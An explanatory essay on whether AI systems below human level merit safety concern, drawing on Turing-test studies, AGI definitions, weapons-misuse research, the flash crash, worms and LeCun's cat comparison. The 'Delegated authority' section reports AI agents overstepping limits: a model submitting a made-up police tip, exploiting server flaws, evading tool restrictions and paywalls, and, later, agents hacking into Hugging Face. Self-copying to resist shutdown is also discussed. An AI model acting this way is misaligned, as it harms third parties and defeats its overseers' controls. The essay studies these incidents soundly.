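# Safety Concern About AI Systems Below Human-Level Intelligence

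## What the question is and what counts as human-level

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns machines that match or exceed people, since those are the ones people might fail to control. Some researchers think this work can wait until such machines are close, because today's systems fall well short of a person and working on a distant danger takes effort away from present uses. Others think a system can matter for safety long before it matches a person, because a single ability may be enough to do damage or may indicate what the next system will be able to do, and because some systems might be able to suffer.

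The dispute predates chatbots. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared fear of superhuman AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts and found that most put superintelligence (AI far beyond people in nearly every domain) more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, asked why a catastrophe should stop mattering because it is 25 years off. Etzioni also made a fair point that gloomy predictions tend to leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent.

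### The argument for early concern

Set out in steps, the case for acting before a system reaches human level runs as follows.

1. The system has a partial capability, meaning an ability it has while it remains below human level overall.
2. That capability can cause harm as it stands, or it signals a more dangerous capability to come, or it belongs to a system that may be sentient, that is, may have experiences that feel good or bad to it.
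3. Precautions against the harm in question work better when people take them early.
4. So proportionate precautions should start now.

Each premise can fail even if the others are true. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so it has a partial capability, but it threatens nobody, so the argument fails. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, lists the harmless calculator among the objections that hardly deserve an answer, and he is right that calculators are not evidence about other machines. But the example does show that being very good at something is no reason for alarm until someone identifies the harm.

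Whether a system below human level is a concern also depends on which harm is meant. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online publication Transformer, argues for early concern because biological weapons and cyberattacks need only narrow expertise. It concedes that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything people can. Anyone worried about loss of control therefore has to argue that a weaker system is a sign of the stronger one, rather than point to what the weaker system might do today.

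Timing is a separate matter. If a danger is T years away and preparation takes P years, work has to begin no later than T − P years from now. Ng's remark is only about T. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that P counts just as much. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say beforehand how long it would take. The reply is good, but the analogy makes it look stronger than it is. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's path, whereas people preparing for a future AI system have to guess what kind of system it will be and may spend years on defences against the wrong thing.

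Even if all three premises hold, they show only that precautions should be proportionate, not how large they should be. Supporters and critics of the precautionary principle disagree about the size.

### What human-level tests measure

Waiting for human-level AI requires a way to tell when it has arrived. A human-level test is any test whose pass mark is human performance. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the oldest one in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

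In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party form of the test, with each judge talking to a person and an AI system at once for five minutes. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants, and tested four systems: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. They picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the person, ELIZA 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%. The researchers later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges in that test picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time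 and ELIZA 17%.

GPT-4.5 scored 73% when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person at home with internet slang. When they told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test, it scored 36%. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both cases, so a few lines of instruction decided whether it passed. Judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Jones calls it a game about lying that the models seem to be very good at. A pass is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence, but fairly good evidence of a partial capability that would be useful for fraud.

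Definitions of AGI are broader. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

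| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the totals are out of date, but the scoring method is still instructive. A system with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories gets a middling average that describes neither ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, and they advise people to report the whole profile along with the total. They also grant that equal weights are one choice among several. *Definitional alignment before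 capability alignment* (2026) points out that *A Definition of AGI* leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting should count. In the Turing test, GPT-4.5 scored 36% or 73% depending on how it was prompted.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think "human-level" has more basic problems than how to weight different abilities. On their account, the standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence once machines had mastered it. It is also vague, because any formula that combines many abilities into one number has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. And it is arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they lack human skills such as spelling, yet they are not used as the standard.

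The standard is loose enough that competent people disagree about whether machines have already met it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines have. They reason that we credit other people with intelligence because of their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. According to Johnson's summary of the essay for their university, they sort the evidence into three ascending tiers: adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged in February 2026 that leading language models had reached the first two.

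Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that high scores on known tests do not establish it. They cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people hedged while the models still answered confidently. They also give little weight to the mathematical problems that AI had solved by then, some of which had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were deep. The point about mathematics now looks weak, for reasons given below, but the point about unreliable judgement does not depend on it.

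In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on other grounds to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He points out that a big enough look-up table could return the right answer to every typed question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This objection is strong, but it has very little to do with danger. If the table held working instructions for making a pathogen, a person reading them out would be just as much of a threat as if the table had understood them.

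Whether the advice to wait for human-level AI still supports delay depends on the definition. AI has reached human level by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but not by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, based on their 2025 scores. The choice of definition does not change what any system can do to people. Someone who thinks safety work is premature can still argue that existing systems are harmless or that precautions are too burdensome, but would have to base that argument on what the systems do.

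### Uneven capability

GPT-5 has uneven capabilities (many researchers say "jagged"), meaning that it exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Unevenly capable systems can do many kinds of tasks, unlike narrow systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

An extreme case at the upper end came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the result was verified by the communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The problem's long resistance can't be explained by obscurity, and the result arguably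 belongs in Chen and colleagues' top tier. However, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's run of results.

Elon Musk took the proof to mean that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, responded by pointing to tasks at the low end of AI's range of abilities, as reported in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun wrote that there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere a person could, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. He implied that robots compare even worse with cats. Other users weakened the driving example by objecting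 that driverless cars already carry paying customers and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The comparison with an eight-year-old is harder to rebut, though LeCun gave no measurements. He was also comparing different systems, since the software in a car is not the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The ten scores for GPT-5 are better evidence that abilities are uneven within a single system.

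AI abilities develop unevenly, so a test of general ability cannot be relied on to show when a system has become dangerous in a particular area. Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after their threshold is reached, including AI able to create pandemic pathogens and AI able to carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids.

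Sceptics can use the same fact. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against assuming broad ability from excellence at one type of task, so a proof in number theory is not by itself evidence of skill with pathogens. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the proof should carry over to any task with a definite test of success, including improving AI. This disagreement is about what AI can do, and no definition of "human-level" will settle it.

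### Harm by a system and harm to it

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two ways an AI system can cause harm. A model may obediently help someone with a harmful task, or it may break its rules in pursuit of something its operators never intended. Neither requires general intelligence. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing models are useful to attackers and adds that AI systems can misbehave badly with no attacker involved.

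Harm to a system is a separate question, and only a sentient system can suffer it. The question is most actively discussed for computers built with living neurons, in which cultured neurons receive and send electrical signals as part of a computation. A commenter on *I'm Scared About Biological Computing* asks whether cells trained to play the video game Pong feel stress when they lose, and whether cutting the power kills something. A forum comment is evidence only that the worry exists. But the worry is coherent, and tests of human-level intelligence can't settle it, since mice would fail all of them and most people still think it wrong to torture mice.

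A system's behaviour is enough to show whether it harms people, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the system itself is being harmed. Maudlin's look-up table is a serious objection to relying on behaviour in the second case, since a thing could produce every outward sign of distress and feel nothing. Switching a machine off is the obvious way to protect people from it, but doing so might harm the machine if it is sentient.

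### What safety attention covers

People use "safety attention" to mean different things, which causes much of the disagreement over early concern. The least demanding form is monitoring, which means keeping track of what systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Testing looks for a particular dangerous ability before it appears in use. Safeguards change the system or the access to it, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who may use it. The most demanding form is restriction, which means withholding a system, banning some uses of it or halting development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for something close to restriction when he called for an industry-wide cap on AI development after the Riemann proof, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

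A developer or a government can tie any of these responses to a trigger, which is an observable fact about a system that sets off the response under a rule set in advance. The trigger could be human-level performance, though a few lines of instruction can greatly change a test result, as the Turing test shows. It could also be a demonstrated ability to break into computer networks.

The case for waiting is a serious argument against capping development, because a cap gives up benefits now for protection against something that may be far off or may never come. But it is hardly an argument against monitoring, since keeping records takes little effort and nobody can go back later to observe a system when its abilities first appeared.

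## How systems below human level can cause serious harm

The most direct reason for early concern is that a system might do serious damage without becoming any more capable. It could do so through skill in one dangerous domain, by acting faster than people can intervene, by copying itself, or by using authority that someone carelessly gave it. In each case, the severity of the harm depends on where the events leading to it are interrupted. Sometimes a small obstacle is enough to interrupt them. A five-second pause in trading helped end the market crash of May 2010, and a spam filter stopped an AI system's invented evidence from reaching murder detectives.

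### Skill in one dangerous domain

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, to talk about how someone might misuse AI software like its own. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues then used the firm's drug-design program to generate poisons, and published the results in 2022. The program produced 40,000 substances in less than six hours. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that these included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the firm's scoring method predicted to be more toxic than VX. The program was a narrow system that could only propose molecules and score them.

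The researchers made and tested none of the substances, so the 40,000 are predictions, and nobody knows how many are right. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone demonstrated that the software helps people develop weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. They may both be right. The software shortens the search for toxic molecules, but many poisons are already known, and the software doesn't help an attacker make or use one.

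Biology is more worrying than chemistry because infectious agents spread, so a small release can grow into a large outbreak. Biological design tools are programs that propose or assess biological structures such as proteins and genetic sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined 57 of the most advanced tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone can download them and their makers cannot withdraw them. The *International AI Safety Report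 2026* (2026) cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

These ratings describe what a tool could contribute to an attack, so a tool can rate red even if no one has misused it. In the most striking result so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in 2025 that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses do not infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics. But the result shows that skilled scientists can turn an AI-designed genome into a virus that replicates, at least a very simple one.

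*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people without those skills. In the experiment, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the practical work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use the leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

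This is the best evidence sceptics have that a model can score highly on biology questions without being able to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Far fewer succeeded in either group, leaving only nine successes to compare. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes would miss a real doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

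Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. But their participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, gives a more worrying account of the wider evidence. It says controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this.

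The trial also provides little evidence about experts. Transformer's example of biological risk was a malicious expert with a powerful biological model, and an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the novices often could not. There are far fewer malicious experts than malicious beginners, but an expert would get much more out of the tools. In either case, someone has to want the weapon and do the physical work. A RAND report from August 2026 accordingly directs its nine proposed measures at the range of people who might use AI to make and release a weapon. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND considers the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists and companies develop suitable safeguards.

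### Skill at breaking into computers

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so there are fewer obstacles to using an AI system's abilities to cause damage. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers learned of them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the programme's first members.

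Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model with uneven capabilities, and its hacking ability was dangerous whether or not its other abilities reached human level. Gary Marcus agreed, although he is among the best-known critics of claims that AGI has arrived. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he called the question of whether the model was AGI a red herring, since AI can cause harm without being AGI. He also quoted a doubter who said the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model.

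Epoch AI, an outside research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the weakness to make the program do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Mythos Preview also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated network attack that every other model had failed in all ten.

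The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into Project Glasswing, and an older model might also have found far more flaws with that much spent on running it. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws and perhaps a modest one in finding them, where its main advantage was wasting less of people's time on false alarms.

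This evidence does not show what such a model could do to a well-protected target. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn, who covered the evaluation for the news site Digit, noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, went on general release without any catastrophe. This argument is somewhat weaker because several of those tests were too easy to separate the two models, and some of the comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

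The damage in this domain depends mostly on how quickly people can repair software. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but a defender who finds a flaw still has to write a fix and get everyone to install it. Epoch AI thinks that if Mythos Preview's abilities became widely available, people would have to install fixes much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. An attack on a power grid or hospital network could do catastrophic damage, and ordinarily a malicious person would have to direct the model to carry it out. Some laws and company policies now set thresholds for particular abilities, which could cover a model like Mythos Preview.

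### Speed

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. It lost about 600 of those points in roughly five minutes that afternoon and recovered most of them in the next twenty. Programs far below human-level intelligence did most of the trading.

The two American market regulators investigated and traced the start to a mutual-fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program with a very simple rule:

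contracts to sell now = 9% of the contracts that everyone traded in the last minute

The rule did not take price into account. It was meant to keep the sale small relative to the market, on the assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That assumption failed that afternoon, when high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the rule required faster selling, though hardly any new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders accounted for more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

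An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise. The disorder had already spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

How much automated trading was to blame is still disputed. According to the regulators, the fund's selling program started the crash and high-frequency traders amplified it. The exchange objected that the fund's order made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found in the exchange's records that high-frequency traders had not changed how they traded when prices fell, which suggests they did not trigger the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents'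 house in London, with misleading the market by placing huge orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about whether his orders contributed much to the crash.

In all of these accounts, each program followed its rule, and the harm came from how the rules interacted. No one had to act maliciously, although it was careless to sell $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit. The damage was financial and mostly reversible because an exchange can cancel trades, but speed is much more dangerous where nobody can undo the result.

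### Copying

Some of the worst disasters in history came from things with no intelligence. A virus is genetic material in a protective coat, and it cannot reproduce outside a cell. Whether it spreads depends on R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. An outbreak with an R of 0.9 dies out. One case leads to roughly Rⁿ new cases in the nth round of spread, so if R is 2, there are about a thousand new cases in the tenth round. The influenza virus of 1918 spread through this kind of growth and killed tens of millions of people.

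Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread by the same arithmetic, but much faster. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long. In its first minutes, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000, roughly the number it infected, in less than two and a half minutes. It actually took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic clogged the network. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic alone put cash machines out of service and delayed flights. Six months earlier, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed it.

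An outbreak of a disease or a computer worm stops when it runs out of hosts, because people become immune or computers are patched. An intelligent system might not stop this way. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) worried that a general AI could copy itself onto thousands of hacked computers and become hard to shut down, as computer viruses already are. Tests in 2025 found that leading AI models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to another computer, but could not reliably complete the whole sequence.

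An AI model that copies itself might have fewer machines it could run on than a worm like Slammer, but more ways of getting into them. Slammer fitted into a single message and could run on any vulnerable server, whereas a leading AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive chips, which few machines have. But Slammer could use only one flaw, and a model that can find and exploit new flaws would not stop spreading when people repaired the old one.

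Natural viruses show that copying can reach a catastrophic scale without intelligence or human intent. Computer worms have caused expensive disruption, but so far nothing comparable to a pandemic, and a person had to write and release each one.

### Delegated authority

A system can also do harm simply because someone has allowed it to act. AI companies now sell agents, versions of their models that can operate a web browser and fill in forms. In a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The page didn't describe a suspect, but the model submitted a tip saying that the writer recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

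The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's rules. Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, sharing personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but had not barred it from submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told them on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Anthropic thought the model had been producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. A detective who followed up the tip would have wasted the same amount of time whether or not the model meant to deceive.

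The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of the model's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal effect on the world and were much less severe than ones it had reported in July and September, in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic said that even in those earlier cases, the models were always trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

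Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the October report as "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. The description fits Mythos Preview, which ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. It fits the false tip less well, because nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5 and its instructions allowed it to submit forms. Haiku 4.5 lacked the ordinary sense not to send the police a made-up witness statement. A more capable model might well have that sense, but it could also be better at working around restrictions, since Mythos Preview's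 greater skill made its workaround possible.

The harms described so far are local, and some are barely harms at all, but they become serious when there are enough of them. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor who studies AI governance points out that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, they will make about a hundred serious mistakes a day. These rates are hypothetical, but the false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and at a hundred a day, more than 7,000 similar mistakes could accumulate in that time.

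Even 7,000 false tips would be a large nuisance rather than a catastrophe if the mistakes were independent. But thousands of agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so one unusual situation could lead them all to make the same error at once. The damage would depend on what people had connected the agents to. This route to harm depends the most on human carelessness and is also the easiest to close, because someone has to grant the agents their authority. After Anthropic discovered the incidents, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

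### Do unintelligent machines threaten only individuals?

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known argument that this kind of harm will stay small. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) argues that the danger in AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these machines threaten individual people but not humanity. In his view, intelligence is not a single scale on which machines are climbing towards us, and AI systems are very good in small areas but useless outside them. People who see a machine play brilliant Go wrongly assume it is clever in other ways too, and then rely on it where it is incompetent. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was not built to recognise, or a self-driving car might crash in a situation that nobody anticipated.

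Bundy only partly agrees with people who think AI safety is premature, though they sometimes cite arguments like this one. He objects to worry about superhuman machines partly because it distracts people from the "very real threat from sub-human intelligence". He wants designers to build systems that recognise the limits of their competence and warn users who are about to exceed them, which is a call for safety work on systems below human level. The lack of such safeguards is a fair explanation of the false police tip.

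His argument leaves out misuse. All his examples of harm involve machines that fail, and a failing machine tends to do its damage a little at a time. The program that proposed 40,000 poisons was working within its area of competence, so a warning about its limits would have protected nobody. The same is true of a model that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software at an attacker's request. When a malicious person supplies the purpose and does whatever the machine can't, the machine's incompetence at everything else no longer protects anyone.

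Bundy's two categories, harm to individuals and the end of humanity, also leave out most of what people mean by a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that kills a million people or a blackout that lasts for weeks. Expert misuse of biological tools could cause harm on that scale, and so could a cyberattack on essential services, though no AI system has yet contributed to either. The narrower claim that a machine below human level could not wipe out humanity through its own efforts is much more plausible. No known incident involving trading programs, worms or web agents comes close to that, and a biological attack would need a capable and determined person at nearly every step.

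Bundy himself makes one exception, writing that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction. The danger in that case depends far more on the power people have given the machine than on its capability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, and Transformer similarly remarks that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly".

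The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983, would have used satellites to detect Soviet missiles and lasers to destroy them before they reached orbit. It would have had to do this within seconds, so no person could have checked the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was supposed to prevent. Missile-warning systems had already produced false alarms in response to a moonrise and a flock of geese, but in those cases a person was able to call off any retaliation and had enough time to do it.

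## Comparing AI with animals, and the argument that it is less capable than a cat

Bundy thought stupid machines were dangerous because people trust them too much, but Yann LeCun sees their limitations as a reason to worry less. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. He has argued since 2023 that it is too early to work on controlling machines smarter than people, because nobody knows how to build one as smart as a house cat.

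### The cat and the turbojet

Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces a February 2023 post in which LeCun wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached human level, and that it was nowhere near the level of cats and dogs. In October 2023, he told the Financial Times that it was "counterproductive" to regulate AI for existential risk when no system could rival a cat at learning. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, he compared such regulation to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

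LeCun developed the comparison in May 2024, after Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that the problem was urgent. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even "the beginning of a hint" of how to build something cleverer than a cat. He imagined someone in 1925 insisting that the world urgently had to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed, and that engineers later did so through decades of careful refinement. That October, a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the economics blog EconLog listed four things LeCun thought cats had and AI lacked: a grasp of how the physical world works, lasting memory, planning, and some ability to reason.

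At full strength, the argument runs like this:

1. A machine much smarter than people would need at least the four abilities that a cat has.
2. In 2024 no AI system had them, and nobody had a design for one that would.
3. Engineers make a machine safe by finding and fixing the faults of a particular design.
4. So work on controlling machines much smarter than people was premature.

The conclusion is only about machines much smarter than people, so it could be true even if weaker systems were already doing harm.

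LeCun has kept this view since. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", systems that learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan. Brown University (2026) quotes him in April calling it "complete BS" that language models would reach human-level intelligence. In June he said that his own approach might reach it, though not next year, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In July he was still saying that machines could not do "even what a cat can do", as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports.

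Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes a September lecture in Paris in which LeCun cited the limits of language models as a reason to doubt that they could endanger humanity. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reports that he was equally unworried by a run of incidents with AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain a system during a test.

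### Three meanings of "animal-level"

People may compare an AI system with an animal by number of neurons, by results of experiments on animal cognition, or by the range of things the animal does in the wild. The same system can rank very differently depending on the measure.

LeCun has used neuron counts himself. In a February 2024 interview that Language Log quotes, he put a cat's brain at about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections (synapses) each, and treated a synapse as the equivalent of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network:

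800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses

GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. By this measure it was as large as a cat's brain. LeCun argued that it was still not as smart as a cat, so AI must be missing some big idea. But Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, cautions that a synapse and the cells it connects are much more complicated than a parameter. If that complexity matters, GPT-4 was much smaller than a cat's brain, and its size alone might explain why it was less smart. Neuron counts don't rank even animals well by intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

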